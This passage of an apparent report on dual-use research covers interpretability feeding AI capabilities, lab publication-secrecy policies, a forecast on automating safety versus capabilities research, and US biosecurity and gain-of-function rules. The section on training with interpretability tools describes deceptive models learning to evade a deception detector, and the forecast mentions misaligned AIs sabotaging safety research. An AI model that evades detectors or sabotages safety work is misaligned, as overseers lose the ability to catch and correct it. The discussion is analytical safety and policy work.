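| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The toy results come from two-layer models and the perplexities, where lower is better, from 12-layer models. The H3 layer combines a short memory with a long one:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three copies of the input, each weighted differently. In the example, the short memory records that the previous symbol was "a", and the inner multiplication lets "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication lets "2" out.

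Two later architectures continued this line of work. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) took their test tasks from interpretability research. Their architecture matched a Transformer's quality with about 20% less training computation, in models of about 350 million parameters. They also found that these toy tasks ranked architectures in the same order as real text did, so designers could reject a bad idea before training a large model on it.

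Gu and Dao's *Mamba* (2023) combined H3's design with a standard Transformer component and cited the induction-heads task as part of its motivation. What the model keeps or forgets depends on the content of each word. The 3-billion-parameter version performed as well as Transformers twice its size.

A citation alone shows only that someone knew of the earlier work. Hobbhahn and Chan offer better evidence in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, where they say that two recent capability papers cited induction heads as a core motivation and that the papers' authors confirmed this. Those researchers might still have found the same designs without the work on induction heads. Fu and colleagues credit associative recall to a 2016 paper, and they also drew on an older form of attention that needs less compute. The induction-heads paper may mainly have given them a reason to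 think that the toy tasks mattered for language.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. When Fu and colleagues put two attention layers back into H3, its perplexity fell to 19.6, one point better than the Transformer's. But Gated State Spaces, which had done badly on the toy tasks, reached 19.8 with the same addition. So most of the hybrid's advantage over the Transformer did not depend on H3's special design.

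The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with closing most of the gap between state-space layers and attention, and says that Mamba's approach replaced H3's fixed construction a year later. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concluded that H3 and Hyena would probably not bring advanced AI much closer. One commenter added that no capability gain credited to interpretability seemed to have lasted as models grew. Neither the post nor the comment considered Mamba, so they are weak evidence about what this line of research led to.

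Another commenter objected that interpretability had produced just as few lasting gains for alignment. The commenter argued that capabilities researchers will make more use of a general discovery because there are more of them and their problem is easier, and therefore wanted interpretability researchers to study narrower subjects, especially models' values. One reply was that one more solution to an easy problem adds little because many already exist, while a single workable approach to a hard problem could help a great deal. Another was that broad research can reveal dangers nobody knew to look for.

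### Deciding what to publish

H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post. They listed three ways interpretability could advance capabilities: by directly revealing how to build a better model, by inspiring someone else's design, or by giving developers tools to find and fix faults faster. They knew of no case where it had directly revealed a better design. But they expected the risk to grow as the field succeeded, since the tools that best explained models would probably also be the most useful for improving them.

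The main argument for publishing is that alignment is probably too hard for small, isolated groups to solve. Publication lets newcomers contribute, helps researchers build careers and exposes mistakes. The argument against is that most readers of a machine-learning paper care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take a paper back once it is out. A few discoveries also account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that a sixth, much more important one will be harmless.

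Hobbhahn and Chan recommend "differential publishing", or choosing the audience for a piece of research according to how risky it is. A researcher could send a private document to a few trusted people, post on an alignment forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference. They consider a basic insight into how networks learn riskier than a method for detecting a particular concept inside a model. Finding another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk.

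The researchers they consulted disagreed. Neel Nanda, a main contributor to the induction-heads paper, wanted a large, open field and thought secrecy would do more harm than most capability side effects. He thought choosing what to work on mattered more than choosing whom to share it with, and that beginners worried far too much. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making models easier to interpret make them perform worse. He also argued that if work is too dangerous to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Another researcher expected that understanding models well enough to align them would carry a high risk of massive capability gains, and wanted confidentiality agreements ready before that happened.

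MIRI had already tried a much stricter policy in 2018, when it decided to keep most new results internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) explained that nobody could tell in advance what MIRI's theoretical work might make possible. The work might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds on an answer. Programmers can use it to see how large an error could be, but it doesn't make computers any faster, so MIRI could safely share a similar discovery. Or the work might resemble probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

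Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Some had caught themselves avoiding ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet considered. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. The new policy let them develop an idea first and consider its effects later, before releasing it. Soares also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and raise money, and other researchers would benefit less from its work.

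By the end of 2020, MIRI's main secret project had "largely failed", according to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). The project had sought a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI still received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Most of its other research also stayed undisclosed by default, though it published some theoretical work on agency. In 2023 MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and communications, after losing hope that alignment research would succeed in time.

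Most ambitious research fails, so the failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake. But outsiders can't judge whether criticism would have saved the project or whether its results would have helped anyone build more capable AI, and they can't learn much from what went wrong.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* tried to turn similar worries into rules for a company. Conjecture, which worked on alignment, wanted to contain information that could speed up AI. This included code for training networks faster, and even the fact that the company was interested in a technique that others had already published. The policy gave each project one of three levels:

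- *Secret* projects had a written list of the individuals who could know about them.
- *Private* projects were open to named groups, which could include other organisations.
- *Public* projects were open to anyone.

A new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities started out secret. The company limited access to secrets even among its staff because people leak. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%.

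The policy acknowledged that secrecy could isolate employees whose friends were mostly colleagues, and that a stressed or lonely person is more likely to talk. It suggested giving everyone at least one project that wasn't secret, but did not guarantee this.

Readers worried more about delay. Every member had to agree before a secret project could become private or a private project could be published. Publication also required the agreement of a strong majority of trusted outsiders, who might take months to answer. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a team of five will be unanimous 59% of the time and a team of 15 only 21%. One reader noted that the chief executive, as the single coordinator, would know every secret and have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

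Other arrangements are less rigid. Anthropic has said that it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release separately and formally reviews difficult cases. One supporter of interpretability has proposed a network across organisations whose members would share results freely but promise not to use them to advance capabilities. The network would preserve more collaboration than MIRI's policy did, but the promise would be hard to enforce, especially for members whose employers build frontier models.

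### Training models with interpretability tools

Keeping an interpretability discovery secret cannot confine it to safety work if the developer that made it also trains models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* treats better models as evidence that interpretability research is worthwhile. It argues that long study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements, and calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Someone worried that safety research also advances capabilities would see that path as the problem.

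The most direct path is to use interpretability during training. Preference training can reward an answer that doesn't match what the model has computed internally. If researchers could detect the mismatch, they could penalise it. Nanda thought this "interpretability-assisted RLHF" could easily improve both capability and alignment, and that researchers should practise it to learn whether it worked. He also said it might break the interpretability tools and make the remaining failures harder to notice.

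Hobbhahn and Chan had a similar worry about developers training against tools for detecting deception. Training might remove the deception, or it might change the model's internal workings so that the tool no longer detects it. Suppose that ten of a developer's experimental models are deceptive and a detector catches nine. If the developer uses the detector only as a test, it can discard those nine and miss one. If it instead trains all ten until the detector flags none of them, six might become honest while three learn to evade the detector. Training would then have cut the number of deceptive models from ten to four, but the detector would miss all four.

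Having fewer deceptive models is better if the developer would have released all ten anyway, but worse if it would have acted on the warnings. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve so that training cannot adapt to all of them. This gives a developer a safety reason to withhold some interpretability tools from its own training teams, even if publishing the tools would not advance capabilities.

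### Automated research

An AI agent that can run experiments is even more flexible than an interpretability tool. A company can use the same agent to find cheaper ways to train models and better ways to detect lying. The agent's effect on safety therefore depends partly on how the company divides the agent's time between these tasks, and partly on which one it does better.

One 2026 forecast concludes that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. The forecaster scored ten areas on seven factors, such as how easily a researcher can tell whether an experiment succeeded. A higher score means that AI should be able to speed up the area sooner:

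| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 | Software for AI agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Cheaper training and inference | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Training data | 6.22 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Training after pretraining | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

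Clear feedback was the factor that most favoured capabilities: the capabilities areas averaged 7.5 out of 10 and the safety areas 3.4. Researchers can measure whether a new training method is faster, but there may be no test of an alignment theory that they can run in time.

However, the forecaster gave equal weight to whether a shortage of compute holds an area back, and here safety had almost as large an advantage, scoring 8.1 against 4.5 for capabilities. Extra AI researchers can do little for a project that is short of chips. Clear feedback adds about 1.2 points to the capabilities lead, and dependence on compute subtracts about 1.1. Most of the remaining lead comes from the forecaster's judgements that safety research needs more original insight, that companies have less commercial reason to automate it, and that a misaligned AI might deliberately do it badly. Doubling the weight on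 compute would cut the gap between the two averages from 1.24 to about 0.14.

The scores are rough. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and combined personal ratings with those of three chatbots. The scores also don't translate into dates, so the gap could be a few months or several years.

A critic in the comments thought there was a good chance that AIs would not sabotage safety research. The forecaster replied that removing this factor would not change the conclusion, and the published numbers confirm this. The critic also argued that capabilities researchers could lose much of their advantage in feedback. The obvious way to test whether an AI can do week-long tasks is to give it some, so tests get longer as AIs improve, while many safety experiments could still use tasks lasting minutes or hours. The critic made exceptions for pretraining, where perplexity gives a quick measure,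 and for work on making an existing model cheaper to run.

Another commenter noted that some safety research can use a lot of mediocre work. A thousand clumsy attempts to hide malicious code could help researchers test their safeguards, but a thousand mediocre pretraining ideas would probably be useless. The forecaster agreed that this favoured AI control and dangerous-capability evaluations, but did not change the overall conclusion.

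If the forecast is right, one remedy the forecaster suggests is for a company to use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The company could also promise a fixed share of its compute to automated safety research.

The value of a head start depends on how much the model speeds up each kind of research. Suppose it doubles the speed of safety research and multiplies the speed of capabilities research by ten. During a one-month head start, safety researchers make two months' worth of progress, while capabilities researchers, without the new model, make one. Once the capabilities researchers get it, they close the gap in about four days. If the model also speeds up safety research tenfold, safety researchers gain a lead of nine months of ordinary progress, and the capabilities researchers don't catch up. Early access therefore helps least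 in the situation the forecast predicts, unless researchers also make safety work easier to automate.

The forecaster proposes several ways to do that, including building automated research systems now, writing detailed project plans for AIs to carry out, and making more safety problems measurable. Some of this work could also speed up capabilities research. A program that lets an AI run a hundred interpretability experiments overnight may need few changes to run training experiments instead.

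## How the life sciences classify dual-use research

Some biology research, like some AI research, could serve opposite ends. Biologists call research "dual-use" if it could help either to prevent disease or to cause it. US officials and their advisers have spent more than twenty years trying to decide which of this research needs special treatment. They have tried lists of experiments, lists of microbes, review committees, a funding pause and, since July 2026, a funding ban.

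### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2001 a team in Australia reported that it had unintentionally made a deadlier form of the mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, while trying to develop a contraceptive vaccine for mice that were damaging crops. The team had added a mouse gene to the virus, and the altered virus killed many mice that had been vaccinated against mousepox. The result suggested how someone might do the same to smallpox.

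The mousepox study was one of the cases behind the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report after the geneticist who chaired the committee. It named seven "experiments of concern", which would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
- make a microbe more virulent, or a harmless one dangerous;
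- make a microbe spread more easily;
- change which species it can infect;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn it into a weapon.

This test is based on an experiment's effect, so the mousepox study would qualify even though its purpose was pest control. The list also applied to any microbe. Experiments on the list would need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 US institutions.

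According to the National Academies text, the committee preferred better communication between scientists and government to methods that would "identify and prohibit certain areas of research". The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, a training course, calls the committee's report the most influential document on biosecurity since the attacks of September 2001. One of the report's recommendations led to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on dual-use research.

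### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government adopted a narrower version in March 2012, in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). According to HHS, the US health department, it applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. A reviewer had to ask three things about a project:

1. Does it use a listed agent or toxin, such as anthrax, plague, Ebola or highly pathogenic bird flu?
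2. Will it have a listed effect, such as making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, or recreating an extinct one?
3. Could someone directly misuse the results to cause serious and widespread harm?

A project was "dual-use research of concern" only if all three answers were yes. The two lists allowed 105 combinations of agent and effect, and reviewers could rule out most biology without thinking about misuse, because any laboratory knows whether it works with a listed agent such as plague. But a list omits dangers nobody has thought of. Mousepox and the SARS coronavirus were not on the agent list, so the mousepox experiment that had helped to start the discussion would not have counted.

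AI has no obvious counterpart to such a list. A regulator can list the plague bacterium by name, but a general-purpose model may be useful for thousands of harmless tasks and a few harmful ones.

A companion policy of September 2014 required universities and other institutions to review their own projects. HHS explained that institutions know the research in their facilities best. That is a good reason, since an outsider might not notice that an apparently routine step would make a virus more stable. But the reviewers may be colleagues of the person whose grant is at stake, and their employer also benefits from the grant. Staff who classified research inside an AI company would have the same conflict of interest.

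### The bird-flu papers

When the 2012 policy appeared, the advisory board was already dealing with two papers on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread on its own. Kawaoka's team combined an altered H5N1 gene with seven genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus.

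In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers also agreed to stop such experiments. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes this as a year-long moratorium. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the researchers wanted to give the community time to respond, and they resumed in January 2013.

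Fouchier's virus is easy to classify under the 2012 policy. Bird flu was a listed agent, the experiment made it more transmissible between mammals, and an attacker could in principle follow the published recipe. Kawaoka's hybrid fits less neatly because only one of its eight genes came from the listed virus. The classification only required somebody to weigh the risks and benefits, and did not determine whether anyone should publish the papers.

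The board reviewed the papers a second time on March 30, 2012, the day after the government released its policy, and this time recommended publishing revised versions of both. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board had heard that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds. Both papers appeared in full within three months. They still contained the details that had worried the board in December, so the recommendation changed mostly because its members judged the danger and the benefits differently.

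### From a pause to a new policy

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories involving anthrax and forgotten vials of smallpox, the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" studies of influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research* defines these studies as work that makes one of the viruses more able to cause disease, or more transmissible among mammals by respiratory droplets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, said it had paid for such studies to learn which viruses might cause a pandemic.

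A framework for reviewing this research replaced the pause in December 2017. It applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning microbes that researchers had made more virulent or transmissible and that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development. Only three projects went through the review in its first few years. This could mean that very little research was this dangerous, or that funding officials seldom recognised it.

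The table shows how the categories changed.

| Policy | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents and toxins, seven effects | Review and safeguards |
| 2014 pause | Enhancing influenza, SARS or MERS viruses | No new federal funding |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | Health department review before funding |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus any pathogen enhanced to pandemic potential | Institutional review, with federal review of the riskiest work |
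| 2026 | Any biological agent, seven effects, serious consequences | No federal funding |

The 2024 policy merged the earlier documents. It covered more research than they had, but less than a proposal from the previous year would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It also dropped the term "gain of function", which the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health called somewhat vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn few details about the risky projects, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times*.

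Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order called for an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," bringing back the abandoned term. The government missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

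### The 2026 funding ban

The U.S. Government issued its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and describes the change as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. The seven effects are almost the same as in 2012, but they now apply to any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food or materials.

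Research is "dangerous gain-of-function" if it could have serious consequences for society and it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the listed effects. "Seeks" refers to the researcher's intent and "achieves" to the actual result, while "substantial risk" requires a forecast. Without the condition about serious consequences, the definition would cover most of microbiology. Helping a fungus spread between garden roses has a listed effect, for example, but it would be hard to argue that it endangers society. The policy's examples of serious harm include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

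A researcher who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the university's reviewers assess the risks and benefits, and a new independent board decides whether to recommend it. The board must make sure the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, which is ineligible whatever the safeguards. The plan for reducing risk therefore has to change the experiment itself, not just add safeguards.

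The policy also says reviewers should weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. This makes the definition less objective than it looks. Two reviewers could agree about everything an experiment would do to a virus but classify the experiment differently because only one expects it to lead to a vaccine.

The best argument for a ban is that a laboratory and its funder get much of the credit for a risky experiment, while an escaped virus could harm people worldwide. Local reviewers are likely to give those people too little weight. Critics reply that the ban could stop useful work too. ASM, a society of microbiologists, said that the broad categories would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch was less pleased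 than in 2024. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes his view that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

Penalties add to the uncertainty. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and officials may treat an individual's violation as the university's. If a researcher sees a 5% chance that officials will later object to an unreported project and impose the full penalty, the expected loss is 0.05 × 5 years, or three months of funding. The independent review should take about 90 days but delays only one project, so reporting is safer even at lower odds. Avoiding the topic altogether may be safer still. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on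 all infectious-disease research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

The ban does not cover most computer research. A team may use federal money to develop software that designs a new virus, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once the team proposes to make the virus. The White House will set up a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI, so this exemption may change.

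At the end of 2026, the July policy is in force, but agencies have not fully implemented it. Its deadline for guidance is 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which passed on November 17, and says that projects flagged under the 2025 order must stay paused until NIH's own requirements are ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still treated the guidance as pending. Separate regulations on who may possess the most dangerous microbes remain in force and still use a list.

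### Whether the Wuhan work was "gain of function"

Few people outside biology had heard of these categories before the COVID-19 pandemic. NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there took a bat coronavirus called WIV1 and replaced its spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, with spike proteins from other bat coronaviruses.

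During the funding pause in 2016, NIH managers asked an internal committee whether the next coronavirus experiments counted as gain of function. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns against such research, reconstructs the episode in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. NIH let the work continue because it did not expect the hybrid viruses to be more dangerous in mammals, but it told the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

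In one experiment, mice with a human receptor became sicker from a hybrid virus than from the bat virus WIV1. In an October 2021 letter to Congress, Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. But he also said the work fell outside the 2017 definition, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. When a member of Congress asked him in May 2024 whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, Tabak said it had in the generic sense of the term, but he distinguished this from the kind the government regulated.

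His two statements are consistent. In the broad sense, gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, including one that makes bacteria produce insulin. The regulated category was far smaller. NIH could reasonably say that only this category had legal consequences, and that reviewing all research in the broad category would make dangerous proposals harder to spot among the harmless ones.

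Critics also had reason to complain about NIH officials' flat denial in 2021 that the agency funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Most listeners would have assumed that this ruled out making a virus that caused worse disease in mice. The official classification also depended on a forecast made before the experiment, which turned out to be wrong. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, notes that the terms for this research have varied over the years, which made it easier for the two sides to misunderstand each other.

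The 2026 definition might have led to a different answer, since an experiment can now qualify because of a result it "achieves," even if nobody expected that result. Researchers who see such a result must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The researchers would still have to decide whether the hybrid could cause serious harm to society. How the experiment is classified does not show how the pandemic began, and NIH said that the viruses in the experiment were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

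### How consistently reviewers apply the categories

A definition is of limited use if the result depends on who applies it. Nobody appears to have published a study in which independent committees classified the same experiments under these policies, so how often they would agree is unknown. The H5N1 vote gives a rough idea of how much experts can differ. It split 12 to 6, which means two members chosen at random would disagree 47% of the time. But they were voting on publication, and might have agreed that the research was dual-use.

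In 2025, NIH leaders and staff disagreed over how to classify projects under the new executive order. NIH asked staff at its infectious-disease institute which projects might fall under the order. They drew up a list, decided that some of the projects did not qualify, and submitted a shorter one. NIH said the staff had made that judgement "inappropriately", according to its account reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Matthew Memoli, by then the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list so that NIH could pause every project on it.

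About half of the 40 paused projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and found that officials had flagged 12 of them for resistance to treatment. Biologists often add an antibiotic resistance gene to a bacterium just to find the cells they have altered. This could be dangerous if it made the disease harder to treat, so a reviewer has to know which antibiotic the gene resists and why it was added.

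The staff therefore had a good case for using their expertise. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden disaster. Memoli's defenders can reply that the order covered potential cases, that a temporary pause left time for a closer look, and that an institute should not be the only judge of research it has chosen to fund. But the pause was still in place more than a year later. ASM (2025) led 40 organisations in a letter objecting to the suspensions.

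Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group. The order could therefore have stopped about 40 NIH awards or more than 200, depending on how officials read it.

Anyone who does measure agreement will have to be careful with the figures, because dangerous projects are rare. Imagine that two committees each review the same 100 proposals and flag five, but only two proposals are on both lists. The committees agree on 94% of the proposals, which sounds excellent. Yet they disagree about six of the eight that either of them thought dangerous. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, makes the problem visible:

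kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each committee flagged 5% of proposals at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The 2026 policy could produce some of the missing data. The independent board may audit up to 25% of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous, and the White House may check whether agencies apply the rules consistently. If the board classified the audited projects without seeing the researchers' answers, it could publish a useful error rate.

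### The Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose

International law relies on purpose instead. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bars countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Federal Register (2014) notice on institutional review cites this test and a similar US criminal law.

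The Convention names no permitted or forbidden microbes, so it does not become outdated when someone creates a new one. A microbe's type and quantity also provide some evidence of purpose. A few grams of anthrax may be enough to test a vaccine, while several tonnes would be hard to explain. But the Convention does not list research among its forbidden activities, and it has no inspectors to check a country's stated motives. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining.

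Purpose is especially hard to judge in defensive research. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that US agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. Russian scientists had already reported making such a strain. Officials said the projects were defensive and therefore legal, and they had a serious argument, because nobody can be sure that a vaccine works against a new strain without testing it against that strain. Evaluators who remove an AI model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability face a similar difficulty.

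Opponents of such projects worry about how other countries will see them. If a rival country secretly made vaccine-resistant anthrax and called it defence, the United States would probably not believe it, and might start a similar project in response. Biodefence work can also be a direct source of attacks. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The Fink committee, which reported soon afterwards, expected biodefence to pose the most severe dual-use dilemmas.

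The same experiment can pass a test of purpose and fail a test of effect. A laboratory that made a tiny amount of vaccine-resistant anthrax to develop a better vaccine could argue that the Convention permits the work. The same project would probably be ineligible for federal money under the 2026 policy, because it deliberately weakens a vaccine's protection. The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other countermeasures, but the laboratory would have to test its vaccine without making the strain.

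## Boundary disputes over basic research, cryptography and nuclear physics

Officials drew most of the lines around dangerous biology, but scientists have also drawn lines around their own work, usually to get public money or to keep governments from interfering. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examined three cases of this boundary-work. Gieryn noted that schools taught chemistry but not alchemy, and the US funder NSF supported some physicists but no psychics, even though philosophers had never agreed on what makes science unique.

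### How scientists described science to different audiences

John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London, wanted the public to pay for more research and scientific education. The churches were an obstacle because they had great influence over schools and universities. Engineers were another because many people believed that self-taught craftsmen had built Britain's steam engines and telegraphs without help from science.

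When Tyndall compared science with religion, he called science useful and based on observable facts. He encouraged a test of prayer, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for one hospital's patients and death rates there would be compared before and after. When he compared science with engineering, he stressed theory instead. Brewers had learned from experience how to make beer, he said, but could not explain why it sometimes went bad. He also thought science needed no practical justification, any more than Homer's *Iliad* did. This answered the prime minister William Gladstone, who often argued that if science was valuable only for its profitable inventions, the government could leave manufacturers to pay for it.

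Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall chose whichever true description suited the opponent he faced. Tyndall's side did well in the end, and by 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6% of all civil expenditure. It is hard to say how much his arguments contributed.

Gieryn's second case is phrenology, the theory that the bumps on a skull reveal a person's character. Its leading defender in early 19th-century Edinburgh, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists had good scientific reasons for wanting him excluded. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. But Combe also threatened the anatomists' authority as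 experts by telling ordinary people to judge the evidence for themselves.

The anatomists won. The university refused Combe its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenology section. Later scientists used some phrenological ideas about the brain without accepting phrenologists as colleagues. Most people would now say the anatomists were right, even though they benefited from the decision.

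The last case is a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons, and that August the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering meeting. The Academy's panel argued that the government should not restrict basic research at universities, because it had contributed very little to Soviet strength. The panel also argued that American technology depended on university research, and hinted that the government should spend more on it. These claims are compatible, since a basic discovery may take years to become a weapon, but the panel emphasized the link between science and technology only when it was seeking money.

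### Basic and applied research

The phrase "basic research" originated around 1920 among US agricultural officials, who used it to mean roughly what people now call applied research, according to the University of Colorado's *The Origins of "Basic Research"*. Its modern meaning owes much to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. In his 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush defined basic research as work performed "without thought of practical ends". He argued that practical advances depend on it, and that applied research will drive it out unless the government protects it. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, though not quite as Bush had proposed.

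The political scientist Donald Stokes objected in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that some research is both basic and applied. He replaced Bush's single line with two questions, whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a practical use in view. Niels Bohr studied the structure of the atom only to understand it, while Thomas Edison worked on electric lighting only for its practical use. Louis Pasteur studied microbes both to understand them and to prevent disease and spoilage. A similar pair of questions would place RLHF under both safety and capabilities, though a regulator with a compute cap would still have to decide how much of it to count.

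The vagueness of "basic research" has helped the people who use the term. *Yes, but what do you mean by basic research?* (Science|Business, 2006) describes the sociologist Jane Calvert's interviews with 49 researchers and policy-makers in Britain and the United States. She found six main ways of defining the term, and some people changed definitions during a single interview. One biologist said research was basic "if you don't know what you are going to do with the information". Another researcher used the word with companies to make clear that the work was unlikely to produce anything patentable during the grant.

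Calvert found that scientists could call their work basic to protect it from evaluation and demands for practical results, or make it look more applied when that would help. Policy-makers did this too, moving nuclear fusion from applied to basic research because a working power station was a long way off. One official explained that an applied programme has to show how soon it will be practical, so calling it basic might "defer the evaluation somewhat". Fusion could reasonably be called either, but the change made it harder for politicians to complain about slow progress.

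The interviews show how people use the term, but not how often they do so or how much money it brings them. The tax records of Chinese companies could show this for relabelled expenses. Still, *Beyond the Linear Model* (Bychkova and Pupysheva, 2024) reports similar behaviour among scientists, who either separated their work from applied tasks or made it look more applied than it was. Bush's distinction has lasted as a way of speaking, largely because nobody ever had to place a project permanently on one side. Calvert's suggestion of finding a better term met with little enthusiasm.

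### Cryptography and the 1985 directive

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, was largely secret government work in the United States until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish powerful new methods. In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a society of engineers, warning that papers at its coming symposium might lead to prosecution under an arms export law. He gave only a home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The agency's director later denied any attempt to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone.

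The symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would support them legally, and the government took no action, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an appendix to the Academy report that Gieryn studied.

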